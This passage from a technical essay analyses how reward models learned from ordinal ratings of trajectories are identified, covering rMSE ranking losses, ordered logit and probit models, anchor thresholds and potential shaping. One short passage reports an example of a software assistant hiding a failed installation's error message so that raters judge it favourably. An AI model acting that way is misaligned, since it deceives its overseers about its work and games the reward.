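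Without noise, the classes are successive intervals of the true return, so r* is order-consistent. For any order-consistent reward function, the returns in every possible draw are in the same order as the class numbers, so each rank equals the class number and the loss is zero. Since r* has zero loss, every minimiser must have zero loss in every draw. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw. Under a minimiser, their ranks in that draw equal their class numbers, so the higher-rated trajectory has the higher return. Every minimiser is therefore order-consistent.

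The solution set is "complete" as well as "minimal" because it includes every reward function that agrees with the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues add, correctly, that no other objective could reduce the set without further assumptions. Any order-consistent reward function could have been the true one, because a rater who held it, and whose class boundaries lay in the gaps between its classes, would have given the same grades. Theorem 1 thus places rMSE on the lowest rung of the ladder, where only the order between classes can be recovered.

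### Theorem 2: how inexact the ranks may be

Theorem 2 replaces exact ranks with ranks that may each be wrong by up to ε, provided that

ε < (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2)

for n > 2. The limit is about 0.45 for three classes, 0.41 for four and 0.31 for ten. Under this condition, the order-consistent reward functions are exactly those with a loss of at most ε².

If the order is right, every soft rank is within ε of the class number, so the mean squared error is at most ε². If the order is wrong, at least two trajectories have exact ranks that differ from their class numbers by 1 or more. Their soft ranks differ from those class numbers by at least 1 − ε, so the loss is at least 2(1 − ε)²/n. The two ranges of loss can't overlap if 2(1 − ε)²/n is greater than ε², and solving this inequality for ε gives the limit.

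Whether soft ranks are this accurate depends on the scale of the predicted returns. For four trajectories with equally spaced returns, the gaps must be at least 0.72h. To support their assumption of exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues rank lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100 with h = 0.065. The average gap in such a list is about 140 times h, so this is an easy test. Their experiments used h = 1. At that strength, a reward function that puts four trajectories in the right order with gaps of 0.1 has a higher loss (1.01) than one with large gaps that swaps two neighbouring classes (0.5).

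This problem goes away if the model can change its scale, because multiplying the first reward function by ten reduces its loss to zero. Blondel and colleagues note that some models can absorb the regularisation strength into their scale. But r* then minimises the loss only after it is multiplied by a large enough constant.

### How much the ratings leave open

rMSE is not the only loss that reaches the limit Theorem 1 sets on what noise-free ratings can determine. Any loss that is zero when no pair of items from different classes is in the wrong order, and positive otherwise, has the same solution set, the order-consistent functions. One example is the proportion of such pairs in the wrong order. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) describes the probability that items drawn one from each class are all in the right order, and one minus this probability is another example. Any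 reason to prefer rMSE to these losses must therefore come from how well it trains and how it behaves when the ratings contain noise.

If a person sorts 100 trajectories into four classes of 25, the ratings fix the order of 3,750 of the 4,950 pairs. If the returns can vary freely, about 6 × 10¹⁰⁰ complete orders remain possible. An order-consistent reward function can reverse any two trajectories in the same class, even if their true returns differ greatly. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, accept a ranking if it misorders only items whose utilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance. An order-consistent reward function is sure to meet this standard only if the tolerance exceeds the largest difference in true return within a class. Yet it must correctly order two trajectories in adjacent classes even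 if their true returns are almost equal.

More rating classes make the set of reward functions consistent with the ratings smaller. R4 helps by letting raters add classes during training, but it also merges the fine classes for poor behaviour once better behaviour appears. With noise-free ratings, merging two classes can only discard information about order.

The cleaning robot from the previous section shows how the remaining freedom can affect behaviour. Let the reward be s for sweeping and m for mopping, so that doing nothing, sweeping, mopping and doing both have returns of 0, s, m and s + m. The first two trajectories are rated "bad" and the last two "good". A reward function is order-consistent exactly when m is greater than both s and −s. The true values, s = 0.4 and m = 0.6, satisfy this condition. So do s = 0 and m = 1, which make sweeping worthless, and s = −0.5 and m = 1, which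 punish the robot for sweeping. All three reward functions have an rMSE of zero.

### What decides between the solutions

All of these reward functions fit the order of the ratings equally well, so details of the training determine which one is learned. One alternative to rMSE applies a logistic loss to each pair of trajectories from different rating classes, adding ln(1 + exp(−d)) when the higher-rated trajectory's return exceeds the other's by d. A gap of 1 adds 0.31, a gap of 2 adds 0.13 and a gap of 10 adds 0.00005. Doubling all the returns of an order-consistent reward function therefore always reduces the loss, and repeated doubling brings it closer to zero without reaching it. Because the loss has no finite minimiser, the result depends on when training stops and on whatever limits the size of the returns.

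With soft ranks, rMSE does reach zero at a finite scale, but R4 also adds a penalty on the squared size of the predicted rewards. For the cleaning robot with h = 1, the soft loss is zero when m ≥ 1 + |s|. The smallest rewards that satisfy this are s = 0 and m = 1. The fit approaches these values as the penalty's weight approaches zero, so sweeping once again becomes worthless. The same values also minimise the cross-entropy loss for these ratings.

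Whenever the model can set returns freely and all segments have the same length, the smallest rewards with zero soft loss give every trajectory in a class the same return and separate neighbouring classes by exactly h. The rMSE term permits differences within a class, but the penalty tends to reduce them, although Kharyal and colleagues list preserving these differences as an advantage of rMSE over the RbRL loss. A network may not remove the differences completely if its trajectories share many states and actions, and the penalty's weight in their online experiments was small, at most 0.01.

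### Regression on class numbers

A simpler loss treats the ratings as measurements and minimises the squared difference between the predicted return and the class number. If the ratings are noise-free and the model can set returns freely, the five trajectories A to E, with true returns of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, get predicted returns of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. This solution is also order-consistent. Regression selects it because it assumes that trajectories in the same class are equally good and that the numerical differences between classes are meaningful. *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) warns that the second assumption may be too strong.

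These assumptions do more harm when the model is limited. Suppose the robot's true rewards are 0.4 per sweep and 0.6 per mop, the boundary is at 0.5, and the model learns one reward for each action. The person rates four trajectories:

| Trajectory | True return | Grade | Return fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep | 0.4 | 0 ("bad") | 0.09 |
| One mop | 0.6 | 1 ("good") | 0.02 |
| Ten sweeps | 4 | 1 ("good") | 0.89 |
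| Ten sweeps and ten mops | 10 | 1 ("good") | 1.10 |

The last trajectory is far better than the second, but regression pushes both returns toward 1. This shrinks the reward for mopping until one mop is worth less than one sweep, which contradicts the ratings. The model can represent the true reward, which would be acceptable under rMSE. A loss based only on order has a clear advantage in such cases.

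*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* combines the RbRL cross-entropy with a regression whose target is not the class number itself. It adds up the rating y once for each step of the segment, multiplies the sum by α = 0.5 and takes a logarithm. For a segment of L steps the target is in effect ln(1 + 0.5Ly). The spacing between classes therefore depends on the length of the segment:

| Target return | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
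|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Logarithmic target, one step | 0 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Logarithmic target, 50 steps | 0 | 3.26 | 3.93 | 4.33 |

With 50 steps, the gap between the two lowest grades is almost five times the next gap. The paper justifies the logarithm by its numerical stability but gives no evidence that raters space their grades this way.

The method also learns how much weight to give each part of the loss. The regression part contributes L_reg/(2λ²) + ln λ, where L_reg is the squared error and λ is a learned parameter. For a fixed error, the best value is λ² = L_reg, which makes the contribution ½ + ½ ln L_reg, and this falls without limit as the error approaches zero. A network flexible enough to match the targets can therefore keep reducing the total loss by moving closer to them, even if other returns would give a lower cross-entropy. Training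 stops at some finite point, but throughout it the loss pushes the learned returns towards the logarithmic spacing, with no differences within a class.

### Noisy grades and sampling by class

In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues analyze rMSE with noisy grades. They fix a trajectory and average the loss over the grades it might receive. The expected squared error is (R̂ − μ)² plus the variance of the grade, where μ is the trajectory's mean grade, so it is lowest when R̂ = μ. They conclude that rMSE fits the mean grade and recovers the right order as long as better trajectories have higher mean grades.

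This analysis leaves out the randomness from drawing one trajectory per class, and that randomness changes the answer. An exact rank can't equal a mean of 0.6, and it depends on which other trajectories are drawn. A trajectory drawn from the "good" class always has the grade "good". Noise affects the loss by determining how often each trajectory appears in each class.

Let pₖ(τ) be the probability that the person gives trajectory τ grade k, and let πₖ be the share of all grades that are k. If the person grades every trajectory equally often, τ is the one drawn from class k with a probability proportional to pₖ(τ)/πₖ. Now compare two trajectories x and y. By the pair formula for the loss, ranking x above y costs k − j whenever x comes from a lower class j and y from a higher class k. The expected cost of ranking x above y, minus that of ranking y above x, is proportional to

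Σⱼ Σₖ (k − j) (pⱼ(x)/πⱼ) (pₖ(y)/πₖ) = A(x)B(y) − B(x)A(y)

where A(τ) = Σ pₖ(τ)/πₖ and B(τ) = Σ k pₖ(τ)/πₖ. This is negative, so that x belongs above y, exactly when B(x)/A(x) is greater than B(y)/A(y). Ordering all trajectories by B/A therefore gives every pair its cheaper order at once.

The ratio B/A is a mean grade in which each class is weighted by one over its frequency. Uematsu and Lee (2013) prove in *Statistical Optimality in Multipartite Ranking and Ordinal Regression* that if the loss for misordering classes i and j is wᵢwⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ), the best order follows the mean of the scores s, with the class probabilities weighted by w. Sampling by class is the special case s = k and w = 1/πₖ.

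The reweighted mean can disagree with the plain one. Suppose the data contain ten "bad" and ten "neutral" grades for every "good" one, so that the class weights are 1, 1 and 10:

| Trajectory | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Plain mean | Reweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

For y, the reweighted mean is (0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 10)/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 10) = 4.2/2.8 = 1.5. Ranking by the plain mean puts x first, but putting y first gives a lower expected rMSE with exact ranks. The "good" class has few members, so y's occasional "good" grades appear in a large share of the draws.

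Such a reversal can also happen under the noise model in the appendix, where the probabilities of the grades depend only on the true class. Suppose half the trajectories belong to a lower class and receive grades 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 2%, 78% and 20%, while the rest belong to a higher class with probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40%. The plain means are 1.18 and 1.35, in the right order, but the reweighted means are 1.04 and 0.97. The conclusion of Kharyal and colleagues therefore needs an extra condition. For exact ranks, it is enough that all grades are equally frequent, because the two means then coincide. Their offline simulations used balanced classes, but their human participants used the grades very unevenly, and some gave a grade to only one trajectory. That trajectory appears in every draw, so one careless grade can carry as much weight as a whole class.

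Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* that with only two classes, the best order does not depend on the class frequencies. It ranks items by their probability of having the higher grade.

With three or more classes, a program can recover the plain mean by drawing pairs from the whole data set and weighting each error by k − j. Uematsu and Lee point out that regression on class numbers also fits the plain mean. An advantage of the plain mean is that adding more bad trajectories to the data can't change the order of x and y. But it may not be right, because it treats the grades as equally spaced. Someone for whom a "good" is worth ten times as much as a "neutral" might well prefer y. Uematsu and Lee also show that replacing the count of misordered pairs with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic one, can change the best order again unless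 the program adds a correction term.

All these results assume unlimited ratings. If the person grades each trajectory only once and the network can set returns freely, the network can fit the grades with zero loss, including the person's mistakes. It averages over the grades only when trajectories receive several grades or when it must treat similar trajectories alike.

For some raters, every weighting leads to the same order. This happens if a better trajectory always has higher odds of receiving the higher of any two grades, which *Ranking Data with Ordinal Labels* calls likelihood ratio monotonicity. The example violates this condition, because y has higher odds than x both of a "good" against a "neutral" and of a "bad" against a "neutral". The rater model behind the RbRL loss satisfies it, since its log-odds rise with the true return. Given enough grades from such a rater, rMSE with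 exact ranks puts all the rated trajectories in the order of their true returns, including those that noise-free ratings would leave tied in one class. It doesn't determine the distances between the returns, because any returns in the same order have the same loss.

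## What noise in the ratings reveals about distances

A person who sometimes errs misgrades a trajectory just above a class boundary more often than one far above it, so the error rate measures distance from the boundary. Error-free ratings don't provide this information because both trajectories always get the same grade. The ranking loss rMSE uses the error frequencies only to put trajectories in order, but a loss based on a probability model of the rater can also use them to estimate the gaps between returns.

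### From frequencies to distances

The most common model for this purpose is the ordered logit. The person forms an opinion U = G + noise, where G is the true return (on its own scale, not normalised) and the noise has a logistic distribution, and then gives the grade whose interval contains U. If ζₖ is the boundary between class k and class k+1, then

P(class at most k) = σ(ζₖ − G), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

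*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds reward models on this formula. The ordered probit is the same model with normal noise, so it replaces σ with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Solving the formula for the return gives

G − ζₖ = ln [P(class above k) / P(class at most k)]

The log-odds of a grade above the boundary therefore equal the trajectory's distance from the boundary. Suppose again that a person grades trajectories C and D a hundred times each, and calls C "good" 5 times and D 12 times. The log-odds are −2.94 for C and −1.99 for D, so D is better by an estimated 0.95. The position of the boundary cancels out of this difference. With only a hundred ratings each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.0, so even the order of C and D is uncertain. With 10,000 ratings each and the same proportions, the margin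 of error would be about 0.1.

Noise helps only up to a point. If the noise has scale s, a trajectory at distance d above a known boundary gets a grade above it with probability p = σ(d/s). The standard error of the estimated distance after N independent ratings is approximately s/√(Np(1−p)). For a distance of 1, this gives:

| Noise scale s | Share of grades on the wrong side | Ratings needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
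|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 88,000 |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | 900 |
| 1 | 27% | 2,000 |
| 5 | 45% | 40,000 |

The rater's errors carry the information about distance, so the distance is hard to estimate if the rater almost never errs or is very unreliable. The best scale for this distance is about 0.42, at which the rater errs 8% of the time.

Nobody will grade one clip 900 times, and a rater who remembers the last grade would not give independent answers. In practice, the reward model has to pool evidence from many similar trajectories.

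### What sets the unit

If the noise distribution is fixed, adding the same constant to every return and every boundary is the only change to them that leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since σ is strictly increasing, the probabilities determine G − ζₖ for every rated trajectory. All trajectories share the same boundaries, so the probabilities also determine the difference between any two returns. By Gibbs' inequality, minimizing a cross-entropy loss built on the correct model then recovers the returns up to an additive constant.

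The noise also sets the unit, since a difference of 1 means one unit of logistic noise. If the noise level is unknown, the returns can be identified only up to an affine transformation, as with comparisons.

The inferred distances depend more on the shape of the noise than on its size. Suppose raters call three trajectories "good" 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% of the time. With normal noise, the trajectories lie 0, 1 and 2 units above the boundary, so the two gaps are equal. With logistic noise, they lie at 0, 1.67 and 3.76, and the upper gap is 25% larger than the lower one. With only two classes, both models fit these frequencies perfectly, and collecting more ratings would never reveal which is right.

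Alovisetti and colleagues assume only that the noise is log-concave, a family that includes both distributions, and that its variance is at most some known V. They aim only to rank items, but their analysis of choices between items also implies a one-sided bound on distance. If two items differ in utility by ε, a person prefers the better one with a probability of at least ½ + min{⅓, ε/(2√(6V))}. For V = 1 and ε = 1, this minimum probability is about 70%. If the person prefers the better item less often than that, the two items' utilities must be less than 1 apart, whichever log-concave distribution the noise follows.

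Both ordered models also assume that the noise is equally large at every level of return, so they recover the return on whatever scale makes this true. If a person's errors grow in proportion to the return, as they might when someone judges how far a robot has walked, the noise is constant on a logarithmic scale. The model then fits the logarithm of the return, and a policy trained on the result would be too cautious about gambles.

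### When trajectories differ in how much judgements vary

A person may be sure about one clip and undecided about another. Let the opinion about trajectory τ be normal with mean m(τ) and standard deviation s(τ), its spread. With two classes and a boundary ζ, the probability of a "good" is

P(good) = Φ((m − ζ)/s)

Ratings identify only the ratio (m − ζ)/s, where m is a trajectory's mean, s is its spread and ζ is the boundary. With the boundary at 0, a trajectory with mean 1 and spread 1 is rated "good" 84% of the time, and so is one with mean 2 and spread 2. Even the order of the means can't be recovered, because a trajectory with mean 1.5 and spread 3 is rated "good" only 69% of the time, less often than the one with mean 1.

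A third class solves this problem if the noise is normal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove in their Proposition 2 that two known thresholds identify both the mean and the spread. Their setting is the training of language models, where a reward model scores responses to prompts, but the argument applies equally to trajectories. Let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that the opinion exceeds the thresholds ζ₀ and ζ₁, and let a₀ = Φ⁻¹(q₀) and a₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁). Then

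m − ζ₀ = s·a₀ and m − ζ₁ = s·a₁

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates m and leaves ζ₁ − ζ₀ = s(a₀ − a₁), so

s = (ζ₁ − ζ₀)/(a₀ − a₁) and m = ζ₀ + s·a₀

The division is always possible, because the thresholds differ and the spread is finite, so q₀ is greater than q₁. Here are three trajectories with thresholds at 0 and 1:

| Trajectory | Bad | Neutral | Good | q₀ | q₁ | Mean m | Spread s | Mean grade |
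|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.34 |
| Y | 31% | 19% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Z | 38% | 10% | 52% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.14 |

For X, a₀ is about 1 and a₁ is 0, which gives a spread of 1/(1 − 0) = 1 and a mean of 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. For Y, a₀ is about 0.5, so the spread doubles and the mean stays the same. A small share of middle grades indicates a large spread. The last column gives the mean grade, with the grades counted as 0, 1 and 2. It ranks the three trajectories differently from the mean opinion. Z has the highest mean opinion but the lowest mean grade.

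If the program does not know the thresholds ζ₀ and ζ₁, but the person applies the same two to every trajectory, the program can set them to 0 and 1. A trajectory with fitted mean m then has true mean ζ₀ + (ζ₁ − ζ₀)m, so the true means are an affine transformation of the fitted ones.

The estimates can be fragile, though. If 5 of Z's 100 grades change from "neutral" to "bad", q₀ falls to 0.57, the estimated spread doubles to 7.9 and the estimated mean *rises* from 1.2 to 1.4. Having fewer neutral grades implies a larger spread, and since slightly more than half of the opinions still lie above 1, a larger spread moves the estimated mean further above 1. Fang and colleagues point out that thresholds close together give nearly the same information twice, and that extreme thresholds give little information at all.

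Three classes are also too few to check the assumption that the noise is normal, because some mean and spread will exactly fit any three positive class frequencies. With a fourth class, each trajectory's ratings give a separate estimate of the additional threshold. If these estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the noise is not normal or the thresholds differ between trajectories.

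### How well the two-threshold method works

Fang and colleagues call the two threshold labels of a response its anchors. They train a network with separate outputs for the mean and spread, using a loss that combines pairwise comparisons with the cross-entropy of the three anchor classes. They prove that the errors in both functions shrink as the data grow, at a rate set by the smaller of the two data sets. For n examples, d features and functions with about α derivatives, the error falls as n^(−α/(2α+d)). With α = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, so this rate guarantees nothing useful for models of that size.

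In the simulations, Fang and colleagues represented prompts and responses by ten random numbers each, set the true mean and spread as nonlinear functions of these numbers, and drew all labels from the resulting normal distributions of opinion. Over 20 random seeds, the model with anchors recovered both functions better than a model trained on comparisons alone. It kept its advantage when the researchers changed up to 40% of the anchor labels at random. These simulated raters have normal noise and fixed, shared thresholds, so the results confirm that the method can be trained when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether people meet those assumptions.

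Tests on real preference data gave mixed results that mostly favoured anchors. The RewardBench benchmark measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. After training on the MultiPref data set, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss, 73.2% with a learned spread but no anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. The gain almost disappeared with 8 billion parameters and the HelpSteer2 data, where the model scored 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%.

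None of the anchor labels in these tests came from people. Fang and colleagues scored every response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. On their own, these three models reached 93.1%, 86.1% and 81.7% on RewardBench. The baselines had no access to them, so much of the improvement may come from copying a better judge. A model trained on HelpSteer3 with labels from the weakest judge reached 83.8%, above the judge's own 81.7%, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons and a judge's labels together may simply contain more information than either alone. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same extra labels would have been a fairer baseline.

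The tests also depart from Proposition 2, which requires knowing how often each response exceeds each threshold. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, and a language model at temperature 0, the setting used here, nearly does. Their labels therefore contain almost no noise from which to infer a spread. The "spread" the network learns from them is probably largely its own uncertainty about the label, mixed with the human disagreement in the comparisons. Even so, when the reward model had to pick the best of several responses, subtracting a multiple of this spread from the mean led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model.

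### When the grades contain no noise

The ordered logit has no best fit to the ratings of a person who never errs. Theorem 3.1 of Afsharrad and colleagues assumes that some rewards and thresholds put every training example in its correct interval. Multiplying these rewards and thresholds by any c > 1 then reduces the loss, which approaches zero as c grows, so no finite solution is optimal. They state the theorem for comparisons with grades such as "slightly better", but the proof also works for ratings if the return of one trajectory replaces the difference between two rewards.

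For the five trajectories A to E, with true returns 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 and boundaries at 3 and 7, the total loss is 1.22. Doubling the returns and the boundaries reduces it to 0.33, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.014. The loss falls because scaling up makes the assumed noise smaller relative to the returns, and the grades contain no noise. The true spacing has no advantage, since any order-consistent reward function can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero once it is scaled up and the boundaries lie in the gaps between its classes. When the grades contain no noise, the ordered logit therefore distinguishes no more reward functions than rMSE does.

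Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. In their experiments on a Llama model, the thresholds grew throughout training with λ = 0 and settled quickly with λ = 1. The best values of λ they found were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and the data.

With noise-free ratings, the scale depends on the penalty rather than on the person. Suppose there are three classes, only one trajectory is rated "neutral", and the model can set returns freely. For the same grades, the best width for the neutral class is then 2.7 with λ = 0.1 and 1.0 with λ = 1. Penalising the thresholds also doesn't keep the returns finite, although the paper claims it guarantees a finite solution. A trajectory that has only received the top grade always fits better with a higher return, so in a sufficiently flexible model its return still grows without limit, while the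 return of the neutral trajectory moves to the midpoint of its class. The same collapse happens with the RbRL loss, where normalisation hides it.

The theorem also covers noisy raters if the network can memorise a single grade for each trajectory, including mistaken grades. Disagreement between grades of the same or similar trajectories carries the information about distance, and such a network loses this information.

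### The dispute over means

Research on happiness has the same statistical structure. Surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers compare the average happiness of groups. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), Liddell and Kruschke warn against treating such answers as numbers. In one example, a model that treated film ratings as numbers ranked two films in the opposite order from an ordered probit with separate means and spreads, and the ordered probit fitted the data much better. X and Z in the table above are a similar case. Liddell and Kruschke add that researchers cannot detect the problem with certainty while treating the grades as numbers, and recommend ordered-probit models.

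Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that the ordered probit does not settle the matter. They fix the two thresholds at 0 and 1 and calculate a mean and a spread for each group, as in Proposition 2. In one example, 55% of both groups are "not too happy", while 20% of group A and 15% of group B are "very happy". Group A's answers are plainly better, yet its estimated mean is lower (−0.18 against −0.14) because its spread is larger.

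Their main, more general objection is that answers in ordered categories fit any increasing transformation of the happiness scale equally well. All such transformations preserve the order of two groups' means only if one group's distribution is at least as high as the other's at every percentile. Two normal distributions with different variances never meet this condition, so some transformation always reverses the order of their means. The version that Bond and Lang (2019) published under the same title concludes that standard methods cannot identify which group is happier on average unless the variances are exactly equal.

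How strong the transformation has to be varies enormously. Suppose the trajectory with the higher mean m₂ also has the larger spread s₂, and replace each opinion u by −exp(−cu). This makes every additional unit worth e⁻ᶜ times the unit below it. The mean becomes −exp(−cm + c²s²/2), and the order reverses when

c > 2(m₂ − m₁)/(s₂² − s₁²)

For X and Z this limit is 0.03, so if each unit is worth 3% less than the one before, X is better than Z after all. Replacing Z with a trajectory of mean 2 and spread 1.5 raises the limit to 1.6. Each unit would then have to be worth only a fifth of the one before for X to be better, which few people would believe about a rater.

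Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply along these lines in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They show that if one group has the larger share of answers above every category boundary, no choice of numbers for the categories can reverse the order of the means. Otherwise a reversal is possible, but it usually requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way. They cite experiments suggesting that people use such scales roughly linearly, though less so when there are only three options. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

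By their test, no relabelling of the grades in the table can put Y ahead of X. Relabelling can put Z ahead of X, but only if the step from "neutral" to "good" is worth more than 11 times the step from "bad" to "neutral". The ordered probit nevertheless ranks Z first because of differences it infers within the grades. Under the normal model, the opinions that produce a "good" average 4.2 for Z and 1.8 for X. The grades record only that these opinions exceeded 1, and the rest comes from the assumed shape of the tail. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such unobserved differences within categories highly speculative. The same criticism applies to the two-threshold estimate of Z's mean.

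Whether this matters for reward learning depends on what the spread represents. If it represents the values of different people and the aim is to maximise their average, Bond and Lang's objection fully applies. If it represents one person's errors about a single true return, the target is the centre of the distribution, and for symmetric noise the median works as well as the mean. An increasing transformation preserves the order of medians but can change the distances between them, so recovering the distances still requires assuming that the noise has a known shape on the scale of the return.

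Unlike happiness surveys, reward learning also requires each return to be a sum of rewards. The cleaning robot's returns were 0.4 for sweeping, 0.6 for mopping and 1 for doing both. Squaring them preserves their order and gives 0.16, 0.36 and 1. But if each action has a fixed reward, the return for doing both would have to be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, not 1, so no such rewards produce the squared returns.

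## From rated trajectories to step rewards and policies

Requiring each return to be a sum of rewards doesn't determine how much reward each step gets, or whether an agent trained on the learned rewards will behave as the person wants.

### Potential shaping

Suppose the returns of all complete trajectories are known exactly. The rewards of single steps can still differ by potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is 0 for states that end the episode. The shaped reward is

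R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the sum of discounted rewards, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel. Over L steps, the return changes by γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_L the last. The first term is zero if the episode has ended, and it shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever. The return of a complete trajectory therefore changes only by −Φ(s₀).

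Consider a delivery robot with three states (depot, corridor and office) and γ = 0.9. It starts at the depot, and the episode ends at the office. The direct route damages the parcel, so it earns only 5.

| | Original reward | Φ(corridor) = 10 | Φ(corridor) = 10, Φ(depot) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to corridor | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Corridor to office | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to office directly | 5 | 5 | 3 |
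| Return through the corridor | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Return of the direct route | 5 | 5 | 3 |

All three reward functions favour the corridor by 4. But anyone who used the second one to infer what the person values would conclude that the person likes robots to enter corridors.

Shaping is harmless only if the agent uses the same discount factor as the formula. With γ = 0.4, the corridor is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 under the original reward, so the direct route is better. Under the second reward function the corridor is still worth 9.

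### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward function leave different kinds of data unchanged. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory and can be any length, and a lottery is a random draw among trajectories with known probabilities.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every starting state |
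| Comparisons of complete trajectories with logistic noise | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same shaping, and multiplication by a positive number |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the changes in the row above |
| Comparisons of fragments with logistic noise | None |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least multiplication by a positive number; at most changes that keep the order of single-step rewards and leave zero at zero |

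In every row, the rewards of steps that never occur in the data are also free. This matters if a program learns a reward in one environment and an agent uses it in another where those steps do occur.

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal every step's reward because a fragment can be a single step or even empty. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so the probability of preferring a step to it determines that step's reward. The proof assumes that the noise level is known.

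These results carry over to ratings of complete trajectories, because the remaining freedom depends only on what can be inferred about returns from the data. Ratings from an ordered-logit rater with known noise determine returns up to a constant, as in the second row. If the boundaries are also known, the first row applies. Ratings from the RbRL model determine returns up to an affine transformation, as in the third row.

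In all three cases, the ratings determine the best policy, provided that the person sees everything that matters. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* where this condition fails, a software assistant hides an error message from a failed installation. A person who takes the absence of errors as a good sign prefers this trajectory, so the program learns to reward trajectories for how they look to that person.

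### Three proofs that the best policy can stay hidden

Knox and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that comparisons based on the summed rewards of segments can fail, for three different reasons, to identify the best policy.

One is a lack of noise in the comparisons. Knox and colleagues' example of a safe and a risky action involves chance, but their second example doesn't. Suppose an agent can end an episode with one step worth −3 or with two steps worth −1 each. The two-step option is better because its return is −2. If its steps were worth −2 each, it would be worse, with a return of −4. A person who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −1 and −2 are both better than −3. They describe how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

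Another reason is that episodes can differ in length. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step's reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. But the compared segments are equally long, so both returns rise by the same amount and the choice probabilities stay the same. Noise in the choices therefore doesn't help distinguish the two reward functions. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments, with both simulated and human preferences.

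The third proof concerns segments of one step, which are common in training language models. The discount factor doesn't affect the return of a single step, so comparisons can't reveal it. For the delivery robot, comparisons could reveal the rewards 0, 10 and 5, but not whether γ is 0.9, which favours the corridor, or 0.4, which favours the direct route.

The two papers are consistent because they assume different data. Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given, and their positive results for comparisons require noise of a known form. They agree that error-free comparisons are insufficient when the environment involves chance. They also allow comparisons of complete trajectories or of fragments of any length, and leave open how restricting the length would affect the results.

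Differences in trajectory length explain the disagreement about constants. If no state ends the episode, adding c to every reward is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, so it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If some states end the episode, their potential must be 0, so adding a constant is no longer potential shaping. Complete trajectories then reveal the constant, because longer ones gain more from it. Segments of equal length all gain the same amount, so comparing them does not reveal it.

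Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret, which is how much expected return the chosen actions lose compared with the best ones. They prove that comparisons based on regret identify the set of best policies even without noise, because the segments with zero regret show which actions are best in each state. By the same argument, if a person gave the top grade to exactly those segments that contain no mistakes, error-free ratings of all segments would identify the best policies, and the lower grades wouldn't matter.

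### Why ratings don't show whether longer episodes are good

Ratings based on returns have the same problem with constants, even though each rating concerns only one clip. White and colleagues collect ratings of segments with a fixed number of steps, and Kharyal and colleagues do the same when they collect feedback during training. If every segment has L steps, adding c to every reward adds

C = c(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹)

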